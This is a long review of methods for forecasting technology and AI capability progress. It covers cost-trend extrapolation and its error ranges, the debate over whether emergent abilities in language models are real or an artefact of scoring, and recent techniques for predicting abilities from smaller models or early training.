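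Experts may still help forecast technologies that are too new to have a trend if they assess the design instead of predicting its progress directly. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a method in which experts rate how complex a design is and how much each installation needs customising. Analysts then look up how fast costs fell for similar technologies. For solar and wind power, the resulting ranges overlapped well with the actual costs.

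### Which technologies leave a record

Farmer and Lafond collected whatever cost data they could find. A product has to sell for years before anyone can compile a cost series for it, so technologies that failed early are missing. They then dropped 13 of their 66 series, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and maize, because those 13 showed no statistically significant improvement. They made this selection using each technology's whole history, but a forecaster six years into the record couldn't have known which products would keep getting cheaper. The test therefore left out some of the hardest cases.

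The remaining sample is also lopsided, with 39 of the 53 series coming from the chemical industry. Many of these come from a book published in 1972, so they stop just before the oil price shock of 1973, which could have broken the trends for chemicals made from oil. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis with random halves of the data and got similar results, but both halves came from the same selected sample. Lafond and colleagues acknowledge that their own data set, drawn mostly from the same source, probably has "a strong sample bias".

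These problems make the hindcasts look more accurate than forecasts for an untested technology would be. Poor data partly offset this by making the hindcasts less accurate. Televisions, for instance, became much better as well as cheaper, but a price series shows only the change in price. Farmer and Lafond think cleaner data would have improved their forecasts.

### Applying the formula to AI

The same calculation works for any measure whose logarithm rises steadily, such as METR's time horizon. The main difficulty is estimating the measure's volatility from so few years of data, but the 53 other technologies provide a rough guide. Those that improved faster were also more volatile, with K equal to about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement in log units.

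A time horizon that doubles every seven months rises by 1.19 log units a year, so this relation would give it a volatility of about 0.92. With six years of data, the typical error would then be a factor of 2.7 one year ahead and 7 three years ahead, by which time the horizon would have grown about 35-fold. A factor of 7 is about 20 months of progress, so a forecaster could still usefully say roughly when the horizon would reach a given length. The fastest technology in the set, DNA sequencing, improved by 0.84 log units a year, so this calculation extrapolates the relation beyond its data, and AI's true volatility could be well below 0.92.

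Published ranges for AI may be too narrow. Ho and colleagues estimated that the best models gain 0.55 units a year on their capability scale, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 0.67. Over three years, the two ends of that interval give time horizons that differ by a factor of about 11. Their published range for October 2028, from 2.6 to 30 weeks, is almost exactly that wide, so it seems to include uncertainty about the average rate of progress but not future shocks. If AI progress were as volatile as progress in other technologies, the top of a 95% range would be about 2,000 times the bottom.

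Measurement error is a larger problem for AI than for prices. METR (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The top of that interval is more than a year of progress above the estimate. Farmer and Lafond's method starts from the latest point and also uses it to calculate the drift, so if that point is too high by e log units, a forecast τ years ahead from m years of data is too high by e(1 + τ/m). With six years of data, a horizon measured at twice its true length makes a three-year forecast 2.8 times too long. A line fitted through all the points is less affected by one bad measurement but responds more slowly to a real jump.

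Saturation is a further problem, even on a scale that combines many benchmarks, because the top of the scale depends on the newest tests, on which most models still score near zero. Ho and colleagues think their method probably overestimates how hard those tests are. Scores can also rise faster than the ability they are meant to measure, because developers may train towards a well-known test. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that a measure becomes less reliable once people treat it as a target, and that test questions sometimes turn up in training data, which can also inflate scores.

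AI series are also too short to show whether the formula works for them. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested several types of curve on four measures of capability, in some cases starting from only four or five data points, and could check forecasts no more than twelve months ahead. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the time-horizon data can't yet separate a constant growth rate from a rising one. Forecasters therefore have little data to guide their choice of drift, and the choice matters. If the faster trend of 2024 and 2025 continued, there would be about a 50% chance of a one-month time horizon by the end of 2027. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* treats that trend with low confidence because it rests on seven models.

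### When the drift changes

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* objects that trend extrapolation assumes continuity, so it can't predict breakthroughs or plateaus. It can't predict when they will happen, but a forecast range can allow for breaks in the trend of the usual size and frequency if the forecaster bases its width on past errors, as Farmer and Lafond did by tuning θ. The objection is stronger when breaks become larger or more common than in the past.

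If a trend break changes the drift by δ just after the forecast, the typical error becomes

√(K²(τ + τ²/m) + δ²τ²)

The table applies this to the solar example, where costs had been falling by 10% a year. Each figure is the factor by which a forecast is typically off. In the last column, the rate of decline doubles just after the forecast.

| Lead time | Constant drift | Constant drift, shocks in runs | Drift doubles |
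|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| 10 years | 2.0 | 2.4 | 3.3 |
| 20 years | 3.2 | 4.7 | 10 |

The break has almost no visible effect after one year, but it accounts for most of the error after twenty. Such doublings happen in AI. For example, reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as earlier models on three of Epoch AI's four measures.

The formula gives the same error whether progress doubles its pace or stops, but only a stop can make trend extrapolation less accurate than a forecast of "no change". If progress doubles its pace, the extended trend greatly underestimates it but is still much closer than "no change". If progress stops, the trend forecast is off by a factor of 10 after twenty years, while "no change" is off by a factor of only 2.

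Farmer and Lafond's paper forecasts costs and also extrapolates the growth in solar energy use, without error ranges, to 20% of the world's energy consumption by 2027. That growth slowed, and in 2024 solar panels supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity and a smaller share of all energy.

The more history a forecaster uses to estimate the trend, the longer the forecasts take to recover from a break. If the estimate averages the last ten yearly changes, half of those changes still come from the old trend five years after a break, so the forecaster has corrected only half the error in the drift. A three-year average would catch up sooner, but at long lead times it would make the error from ordinary shocks almost twice as large. A one-off jump would also distort the three-year average more, by adding a third of the jump's size to the predicted change for every future year.

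Forecasters of space launch costs have had to choose which past period to extrapolate from. *From Sputnik to Starship* finds signs that launch costs have fallen more with each doubling of payload since about 2010 than before. Its main forecast assumes that the payload sent to orbit will keep growing at 13.3% a year, the average rate since then, and puts the cost at $300 per kilogram in 2040, compared with about $3,800 today. The paper also tests growth rates from the last ten and the last thirty years. The choice of which type of curve to fit adds further uncertainty that the error formula leaves out. For machines that make hydrogen from water, *The structure of technological learning* shows that several defensible models can give very different future costs even when they assume the same learning rate.

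## Emergent abilities: sudden change or an effect of measurement

If every model so far has scored zero on a task, extrapolating from those scores predicts another zero, even if the next model will succeed. In 2022, two groups of researchers reported that language models had repeatedly gained abilities that earlier models had shown no sign of, which seemed to show that nobody could predict what the next model would be able to do.

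### Abilities missing from smaller models

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022), in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, pointed out that scores on particular tasks can leap even while training loss follows a scaling law. GPT-3 models with fewer than 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) got under 1% of three-digit additions right. The 13-billion-parameter model got 8% right, and the 175-billion-parameter model got 80%. DeepMind's model Gopher showed a similar pattern on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects on which guessing scores 25%. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, and the full 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%. Ganguli and colleagues compared this to the weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than single days. Loss is an average over all kinds of text, so a jump on any one task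 is too small to show up in it.

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) introduced the usual definition, which calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. One of the paper's many examples is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when given one worked example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the cause, and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which kept the usual one-directional design, beat chance once it reached 540 billion parameters and about eight times GPT-3's compute. People who knew GPT-3 well had taken its flat scores across model sizes as a possible sign of a limit, which more scale was enough to overcome.

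The size at which an ability appears also depends on how developers train the model. Wei and colleagues list 14 tasks on which a 62-billion-parameter PaLM beat chance, while GPT-3 and Google's earlier LaMDA, both more than twice as large, did not. The researchers suggest better training data as one possible reason. A forecaster who relied on GPT-3's results would have expected these abilities to appear later than they did.

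### Sharpness and unpredictability

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) separates two properties that people attribute to emergent abilities. An ability is sharp if it goes from absent to present over a small range of model sizes, and unpredictable if nobody could have said beforehand at what size that would happen. A change can be sharp but predictable, as when water freezes at a known temperature. An ability could also improve slowly but unpredictably, if nothing in smaller models showed when the improvement would start.

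How sharp a rise looks depends on the horizontal axis. Charts of emergent abilities usually show compute on a logarithmic scale, where each equal step multiplies compute by the same factor. GPT-3's rise from 8% to 80% on addition took 13 times as much compute. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), training compute has recently grown about fivefold a year, and at that pace a 13-fold increase takes about 19 months. The rise would look sudden over time only if developers skipped the sizes in between, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. The curve's shape between 13 and 175 billion parameters can't be determined from these scores, because the family had no models in that range.

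Wei and colleagues argued that if smaller models lack an ability, nobody can predict that larger models will have it by extrapolating from the smaller models' performance. That is true for a forecaster who has only pass-or-fail scores, but one with a more sensitive measurement of the same models may find a trend to extrapolate.

### Ten tokens in a row

Schaeffer and colleagues argued that the scoring rule can turn steady improvement into an apparent jump. A language model writes its answer as a series of tokens, which are words, parts of words or digits. Suppose an answer counts as correct only if all ten of its tokens are right, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Then

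exact-match score = p^10

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Exact-match score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |

Raising token accuracy from 50% to 80% removes three errors from the average 10-token answer and raises the score, the share of answers that are perfect, by 11 percentage points. Raising it from 90% to 95% removes half an error and raises the score by 25 points. When answers are longer, token accuracy must be higher before the score rises much. With 100 tokens, a model that gets 95% of tokens right produces a perfect answer 0.6% of the time, and one that gets 99% right does so 37% of the time.

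A sharp rise can be predictable under the same formula. If forecasters have good reason to expect p to reach 0.95, they can predict a score of about 60% while current models still score 0.1%.

Tokens aren't really independent, as Schaeffer and colleagues admit. If mistakes tend to occur together, more answers are entirely correct than the formula implies, so the score starts to rise earlier.

On a multiple-choice test, a model gets credit for a question if it gives the correct option the highest probability. On a question with two options, raising that probability from 0.1 to 0.49 doesn't change the score, but raising it from 0.49 to 0.51 gives full credit. This threshold makes the score on a whole test jump only if models cross it on many questions at about the same model size.

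### Tests on arithmetic, BIG-Bench and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. In the first, they had four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, multiply two-digit numbers and add four-digit ones. The share of exactly correct answers seemed to jump with size. They then scored the same answers by edit distance, the number of tokens someone would have to add, delete or change to correct each one, and the models improved steadily. Accuracy also fell with answer length, roughly as the formula predicts. But the test used only four models, and the largest has 26 times as many parameters as the next, so it could have missed a bend in the curve between model sizes.

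For other models, Schaeffer and colleagues had to rely on published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Signs of emergence appeared under at most five of its 39 preferred scoring rules. In a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand, over 92% appeared under two rules, exact match and multiple choice. That share would mean less if most BIG-Bench tasks used those two rules. LaMDA's answers were public, so Schaeffer and colleagues could rescore them. When they replaced the multiple-choice score with a Brier score, which is based on the probabilities the model gave to the options, the jumps disappeared.

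They also warned that anyone who looks through enough performance curves will find some that jump because of noise alone. BIG-Bench has some 220 tasks, 40 scoring rules and 10 model families, which give nearly 90,000 combinations, each with its own curve.

In the third test, Schaeffer and colleagues created jumps on purpose in image processing, where they knew of no earlier reports of emergence. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs. The average error fell smoothly as the networks grew, but the share of photographs rebuilt with an error below a chosen cutoff rose suddenly. They got a similar result with handwritten characters by giving credit only when a network classified every character in a short series correctly. So a scoring rule can produce a jump by itself, though these experiments don't show how many of the published jumps arose this way. Schaeffer and colleagues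 explicitly did not rule out emergent abilities in language models.

### Success rates too low to see

A small test can miss the early part of a rise in ability. A model that solves 0.1% of problems has a 90% chance of getting none right in a test of 100 problems. In a test of 1,000 that chance is still 37%, but in a test of 10,000 the model would get about ten right.

A score of zero out of 100 is compatible with any true success rate up to about 3%. By the ten-token formula, a model with a 3% success rate gets 70% of its tokens right. A model could therefore score zero whether it gets none of its tokens right or 70% of them.

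When Schaeffer and colleagues generated more arithmetic problems, they found that even the smallest GPT-3 model they tested beat chance. Larger tests are cheap for arithmetic, because a computer can write and mark the problems, but expensive for tasks that experts have to set and grade by hand. Those tasks include many that test the abilities planners worry about. Some methods for forecasting an ability before it appears depend on measuring very low success rates, which requires large tests.

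### When only the right answer counts

If users need a model to pass a threshold, that threshold still matters even when a smoother score shows gradual progress. The computer scientist Boaz Barak compares a language model to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle (*Emergent abilities and grokking*, Windows on Theory, 2023). The height the athlete can jump rises gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. In *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (Quanta Magazine, 2024), Wei and others make the same point about arithmetic, where only the right answer matters. The Georgetown research centre CSET adds that a model that can almost do a task is often little more useful than one that can't do it at all.

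Schaeffer and colleagues don't dispute this objection about which score matters. They claim that researchers can use the smooth score to predict the sharp one. The more damaging objection is that they chose the smooth score after seeing the jump. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that their paper doesn't explain how to predict which scores will rise abruptly, or when, so the abilities are "still unpredictable".

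For addition, the obvious finer score is the number of correct digits. But Barak thinks that for many real tasks, nobody knows the component steps until someone has solved the task. Reasoning makes this worse, because one early mistake can ruin everything after it. On this view, a forecaster who could predict a new model's loss exactly might still not know which tasks it will solve that a model with a tenth of its compute can't. CSET gives the example of a RAND experiment in which teams spent hundreds of hours drafting plans for biological attacks, some with a language model and some without. The model didn't seem to help. It is hard to name a smooth measurement that the experimenters could have used to predict the scale at which a future model would.

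The objection about hindsight is weaker for tasks with known answers, because a forecaster can decide beforehand to record, for every task, the probability that each model gives to the correct answer. Wei and colleagues did something similar for six BIG-Bench tasks, and found that the loss on the correct answers fell even among small models whose ordinary scores were flat. But they noted that they could not predict from this the model size at which the ordinary scores would rise. To predict that, a forecaster also needs to know how loss on the task translates into the score.

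The ten-token argument also assumes that loss on the task itself falls smoothly with scale, whereas scaling laws describe the average loss over a huge body of text. Suppose a model learns thousands of separate skills, each suddenly and at a different scale. The average would still fall smoothly, because no single skill affects it much. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss a hypothesis of this kind and call it very interesting. They also accept that some abilities might appear abruptly while others only seem to because of the scoring. We can't tell from a smooth curve for overall loss whether a particular ability appears abruptly or only seems to.

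Part of the dispute is about the word "emergent". *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the research, discusses whether an ability still counts as emergent if it looks sudden on a pass-or-fail score but gradual on a finer one. It does under Wei and colleagues' definition, which doesn't mention suddenness. For a forecaster, it matters more whether the finer score would have given any warning.

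### Abilities that stay sharp on smooth measures

Some abilities seem to appear abruptly even when researchers avoid pass-or-fail scores. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters and tested them repeatedly during training. On eight of twelve tasks, scores improved from the start. On MMLU, a similar Chinese exam and a set of mathematics problems in two languages, the models did no better than guessing until their training loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. On the two exams, the probability the models assigned to the correct option also stayed at chance until that point.

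This is a trend break rather than a jump, because the scores rose gradually once they began to rise. It is partly predictable, because models of all three sizes followed the same curve, so training a small model for long enough could reveal the threshold before anyone trained a large one. But nobody can tell from the flat part of the curve where it will end. The figure of 2.2 also applies only to models with the same design, training text and way of dividing text into tokens.

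Du and colleagues also found that Brier scores improved before the threshold, but they warned that a better Brier score doesn't always mean a model is better at the task. On a question with two options, a model that guesses at random and puts all its probability on its guess has an average Brier score of 0.5. If it learns to give each option 50%, its score improves to 0.25, although it is no better at telling which option is right. Some of the smooth improvement that Schaeffer and colleagues found in LaMDA could therefore come from reduced overconfidence.

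Chance in the training process can also make an ability appear suddenly. Developers start training from random numbers and show the examples in a random order, so each random seed gives a slightly different model. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition from hundreds of seeds at each size, then tested them on longer numbers than those in training. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that had learned a general method and one that had not. The share of successful models mostly rose gradually with size. The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced exact match with a continuous measure of error, so the scoring rule alone did not create them.

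Suppose the chance of learning an ability is 20%, 50% and 80% at three successive model sizes, and a company trains one model of each size. The results will look like a clean jump 64% of the time, and the jump is equally likely to come at the second size or the third. An observer would conclude that the ability needs a certain size, although the chance of learning it rose steadily. Even a perfect forecaster could only have given a probability for each model.

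Zhao and colleagues found the same split in a real language model with half a billion parameters. They made 80 versions of the model by resetting part of its final layers with different random numbers, then trained each version further on news articles mixed with multiple-choice questions from MMLU. When the questions made up 5% of the text, most versions scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10% the versions split into two groups, and above 20% they all scored at about chance or better. A model three times as large did so consistently at 10%. Much of what the successful versions had learned was how to answer a multiple-choice question, which is a modest ability. Nobody has trained a frontier model from hundreds of random seeds, because it would cost too much, so we don't know how much luck matters for models of that size.

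### Sudden changes inside networks

Researchers can look inside small networks to see whether a sudden improvement has gradual causes. The best-studied case is grokking, which Power, Burda and colleagues discovered in networks trained on simple mathematical operations (*Grokking*, 2022). A network first memorises its training examples but fails on new ones. Much later, after further training on the same data, it starts to answer new examples correctly.

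Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to add numbers on a clock with 113 hours, where 100 plus 20 makes 7. The network trained repeatedly on 30% of all possible pairs of numbers. It soon got these right, but needed around 10,000 passes through the training data to handle the remaining pairs. The researchers worked out what happens in the network between these two points.

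The finished network turns each number into an angle and adds the angles, much as one adds hours by turning the hand of a clock. It does this at five different speeds of rotation and combines the results. Once Nanda and colleagues knew the five speeds, they could go back to earlier stages of training and measure how well the network would have done using only this method. They found three phases:

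1. In the first 1,400 passes, the network memorised the training examples.
2. From there to about 9,400 passes, it gradually built the rotation method, while its results on new pairs stayed poor.
3. From 9,400 to 14,000 passes, it lost the memorised answers, and its results on new pairs suddenly improved.

The network switched from memorisation to the rotation method because a common training rule kept shrinking its internal numbers, and the rotation method works with smaller numbers than memorisation does. Without this rule or a similar one, the networks did not grok.

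The scoring rule can't explain this jump, because loss on new pairs, a continuous measure, also stayed high and then fell suddenly. But the measures based on the rotation method began changing thousands of passes earlier, so the general solution was forming before the test results improved. Someone who tested only the network's answers at 9,000 passes would have concluded that it had learned nothing general.

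A forecaster could not have used these measures at the time, however, because Nanda and colleagues had to take apart the finished network to find the five speeds. They also say they have no general way to predict when such a change will come. Applying the approach to large models would require a far better understanding of how those models work. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that such understanding has lagged behind what models can do and risks falling further behind.

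It is also unclear how often anything like grokking happens in large language models. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) caused it in networks that process images, language and molecules, and prevented it in networks that do arithmetic. So grokking isn't limited to arithmetic, but it depends on how the network is trained. Du and colleagues point out that language models usually haven't fully learned their training text, whereas a grokking network has memorised all of its examples. They think a language model might still have memorised some patterns, such as sums, while it is learning the rest.

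*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (Hong and Hong, 2025) describes training a model with 3.6 million parameters to write Shakespeare-like text one character at a time. It reports that the model went from fragments to coherent words at a distinct point early in training, although the loss curves showed nothing unusual. The paper calls this a phase transition, the physics term for changes such as freezing, and argues that its statistics avoid the problem of pass-or-fail scoring because they are continuous. That is doubtful for at least one of them, the number of correct words. A word is correct only if every letter is, so a steady improvement in letter accuracy could produce a sudden rise in correct words, as in the ten-token example.

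### Where expert bodies stand

After Schaeffer and colleagues published their paper, the science committee of the US House of Representatives wrote that "rigorous statistical analysis" had debunked the claims about emergent abilities. CSET considers the question open. It notes that Wei and colleagues had themselves warned that exact-match scoring can disguise gradual improvement, and that it remains unclear whether anyone can predict abilities at untested scales.

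The *International AI Safety Report*, by Bengio and colleagues with guidance from over 100 experts, also accepts that specific abilities can emerge unpredictably while overall performance improves steadily. It adds that researchers disagree about how unpredictable these leaps are and can't yet tell whether new forecasting methods will make them easier to foresee.

Its example of a leap is the addition of large numbers, which models suddenly did much better once people prompted them to work step by step. In a case like this the model doesn't change, so scoring its old answers more finely might not have revealed what it could do. Wei and colleagues found that for mathematics problems the technique beat ordinary prompting only in models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more, so it would have looked useless in tests on small models. To forecast the improvement, someone would have had to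 think of the technique and then try it on a large enough model.

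## Attempts to predict an ability before it appears

Researchers can test directly whether an ability was foreseeable. They set aside the strongest models, predict those models' scores from weaker ones that can barely do the task or can't do it at all, and compare the predictions with the results. If a method reliably beats a simple baseline, then abilities of that kind could in principle be forecast, at least that far ahead. Most of these tests use models that already existed, but in two of the studies below, researchers fixed their prediction rules before the test models were available.

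### From computing power to loss to score

The obvious method has two steps. A scaling law gives the loss that a larger model will reach with a given amount of compute. A second curve, fitted to smaller models, then converts loss into a score on the task. A common form of the second curve is

score = a·e^(c·x) + b

where x measures how badly the model predicts a sample of text outside its training data, and a, b and c are fitted constants.

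The first step usually works well, but the second often fails. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found one reason by tracing how multiple-choice scores are calculated in five model families. A model's loss on a question depends only on the probability it gives to the right answer, but its score also depends on the probabilities it gives to the wrong ones. For example, a model that gives 40% to the right answer out of four will answer correctly if it splits the other 60% evenly, at 20% each, but incorrectly if it puts all 60% on one wrong option. Predicting the 40% exactly is therefore not enough to predict the score.

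On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, the log-probability of the right answer rose closely with training compute (a correlation above 0.75) for about 90% of the questions. That share fell to about 40% when the researchers measured the probability relative to the other options, and fell further when they counted only right and wrong answers. The Brier score, which Schaeffer's 2023 paper had used to smooth away apparent jumps, did not restore the link, because it also depends on the wrong options. Right and wrong options tend to gain probability together as models grow, but for a given probability on the right answer, the probability on the wrong ones varied by several orders of magnitude. These fluctuations do not cancel out over a long test, so to predict the test score, a forecaster would have to predict the probability of each wrong option on each question.

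Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the second step holds. They re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that scores followed the expected kind of curve on 18 (39%). On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, were very noisy, showed no trend, or stayed flat before rising suddenly.

Seemingly harmless choices also changed the results. When Lourie and colleagues measured loss on web text, models trained on one dataset seemed to learn a question-answering task sooner than models trained on another, but the order reversed when they measured loss on code. Scores on a common-sense quiz changed direction in one study but climbed smoothly in another that offered more answer options.

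The 39% figure is the share of abilities whose scores fitted one simple type of curve, and other methods might have predicted some of the other 61%. Lourie and colleagues' data also came from only two projects. They point out that neural networks were notoriously hard to train until researchers learned how, and think forecasting might improve in the same way.

Prediction is difficult partly because the usual loss counts every token equally. In *Capability Salience Vector*, Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025) trained two series of models on the same sources mixed in different proportions, and found that models trained with equal compute scored differently on some tasks. They then used a program to learn which tokens matter most for each ability, and gave those tokens more weight in the loss. This brought the mean squared error of their predictions to around 0.001, or a typical error of about three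 percentage points.

### Predictions from other tests and from extra training

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) predicts abilities from models' scores on ordinary benchmarks, without using compute. In 77 public models, three underlying factors accounted for about 97% of the variation in these scores, and the largest, a kind of general ability, accounted for nearly 80%. The researchers fitted S-curves relating these factors to performance on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. In the standard test, they fitted the curves to 47 weaker models and held out 30 stronger ones. The curves predicted where scores would start to rise sharply, and were much more accurate than curves based on compute. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, and the same formulas gave accurate predictions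 for 20 models released by that September.

The same method predicted GPT-4's scores as an agent from the scores of much weaker models. It also predicted how much step-by-step prompting would help strong models solve mathematics problems, based on models trained with no more compute than the fairly small Llama-2 7B. So once someone has thought of a technique like this, researchers can use weak models to predict how much it will help strong ones.

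However, the method needs some weak models to score at least slightly above chance. It also needs the strong model's scores on ordinary benchmarks, so using it to predict GPT-4's agent scores before GPT-4 existed would have required forecasting those benchmark scores first.

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) studied the harder case in which every available model still performs at chance. Training models further on examples of the task made the ability appear in weaker models, and using more examples made it appear in weaker models still. The researchers fitted a curve to this relationship and extended it down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt to predict when the ability would appear without extra training. On four benchmarks, the predicted loss at which the ability appears was within 0.1 of the true value, or about 10% in perplexity.

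In the best cases, Snell and colleagues could predict an ability using only models trained with a quarter of the compute at which it appeared. Bengio and colleagues reported that training compute has recently grown fivefold a year. If that pace continues, such a prediction could be made about ten months before the ability appears.

### Giving small models part of the answer

When small models all score near zero, forecasters have usually left those models out, switched to a smoother measure, or let each model try every problem many times until it succeeded. Leaving models out shortens the trend, the smoother measure isn't the one people care about, and repeated attempts can take a lot of compute. In *Hinted Scaling Laws*, van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026) instead make the test easier by degrees. They show the model the first part of a worked solution, show it the whole solution with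 some words hidden, or let a stronger "teacher" model influence each token it writes.

With enough help, models that score near zero on their own start to get answers right, and their scores rise smoothly as the help increases. Extra help has much the same effect as extra compute, so a single formula can cover both:

score = σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃)

C is the logarithm of training compute, H is the amount of help, σ is the logistic function, and the three β values are fitted constants. The full version adds a floor and a ceiling. The forecaster fits the formula to small models at every level of help, then sets C to the logarithm of the large model's compute and H to zero.

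The main test used Delphi, a series of models that researchers trained with the same recipe, using between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 arithmetic operations. The largest model solved 25.9% of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast that score to within 3 percentage points, using a teacher and only models with at most a thousandth of the largest one's compute. An ordinary curve fitted to those smaller models' unaided scores gave a forecast 13 points too low. If compute grows fivefold a year, a thousandfold increase takes more than four years, but the forecast would hold for that long only if developers kept using the same recipe.

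Across Delphi and several families of finished models, the hinted forecasts had a median error of 4.3 points on three tests, compared with 21 for ordinary curves. Those curves were a weak baseline, though. In one family, the curve fitted to the two smallest models predicted a score near 100% for the largest, which scored 12%. Predicting zero would have been off by only 12 points. The hinted forecast was still better, with an error of 3 points.

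Random variation between training runs also affected the forecasts. In the Delphi test with a teacher, the mean error was 3.3 points when the researchers averaged several runs at most levels of compute, and 10.2 points when they used one run at each level.

The main results also exclude every family in which no model solved any problem unaided, so they don't show how often the method would predict an ability that never appears.

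Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, feed a model an expert's worked solution and record how well it predicts each token, for instance whether the expert's next token is among the model's five likeliest guesses. A model that can't solve a problem may still assign a high probability to the right steps. The researchers used combinations of these measures to rank 18 models on difficult tests that had played no part in choosing the combinations. The average rank correlation with the true order was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for ordinary loss.

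Ranking existing models is easier than forecasting a future one. Patel and colleagues tested forecasting on a single training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, using the first eighteenth of the run to predict its final scores on ten tests. The typical error was 2.4 percentage points with their new measures, compared with 5.9 for predictions from loss and 5.5 for those from compute. The new measures gave the smallest error on only five of the ten tests, but their largest error was 7 points, while the other two methods each missed by about 13 points at least once. Patel and colleagues did not forecast scores on hard reasoning tests or on tasks where a model acts as an agent.

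Both methods need worked solutions, which are easy to get for school mathematics but much harder to get for tasks that no person or existing model can do. Van Adrichem and colleagues expect suitable tests to become harder to write as models improve.

### Reading the start of a training run

Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast a model's scores instead of using a fixed formula. The network takes the scores from the first 20% of a training run, along with the probabilities the model gives to the tokens in a long sample of text, and predicts the scores for the rest of the run. The researchers trained it on 144 runs of models with up to a billion parameters. On 66 tasks, its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for standard S-curves, even though they gave the S-curves the true future loss.

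The network also worked on models up to twelve times larger than any in its training data, on a model with a different architecture, and on 13 tasks it had not been trained on. It was well calibrated, with 77.6% of the actual scores falling within its 80% ranges. Its accuracy varied between tasks. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings to descriptions, its average error was 0.5 points, compared with 6.6 for always guessing the task's average score. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, its average error was 5.3 points, compared with 7.0 for the same baseline.

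Average error is a poor measure of how well a method predicts sudden rises, because one missed jump among dozens of smooth curves barely changes it. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, instead tried to predict when one ability would appear, and counted false alarms. The ability was induction, which means continuing a repeated sequence. If "K7" appeared earlier in a text and "K" comes up again, the model predicts "7". Earlier research had found that a simpler component, the previous-token head, forms first. It lets the model look back at the token just before each position.

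Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings but different random seeds. The models formed the component in almost the same order as they acquired the ability, with a rank correlation of 0.977. The median warning was 975 training steps, about 15% of training. If the same fraction held for a three-month run, the warning would come about two weeks ahead.

A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but its median warning was only 50 steps, so it mostly detected the change as it happened. Howe had planned to compare the two rules only on how well they ranked the models, and reports that the component did no better than training loss on that measure.

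All 30 models acquired the ability between steps 5,650 and 7,400. Always predicting the midpoint of this range would have been off by at most 875 steps. Howe's rule gave a forecast range of 150 steps either side of its prediction, and the results for all 15 models in the held-out half fell within it. Howe then published the rule before training 20 more models, ten with a different design and ten on a different artificial language. The results for 19 of them fell within the forecast range.

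The interval was not always 975 steps. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step, more than doubled the time between the appearance of the component and that of the ability. But across 80 models, the warning typically came about 84% of the way through the training needed for the ability to appear. A rule based on that fraction passed a further test on five new models. Nobody has explained why the fraction is so steady.

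Howe counted false alarms by training models that could not acquire the ability, either because their training text contained no repetition or because they had too few layers. The component never formed in the ten models trained without repetition. Howe then designed a "trap" language in which looking at the previous token is useful in itself. The component formed in all ten models that could not acquire the ability when they were trained on this language, so a forecaster who relied on it alone would have raised a false alarm for each of them.

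A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying in the model's behaviour, raised no false alarms in any of the 33 blocked models across the whole study, though with so few models the true rate could still be as high as about 9%. In the trap language, this rule also gave a longer median warning of 1,900 steps.

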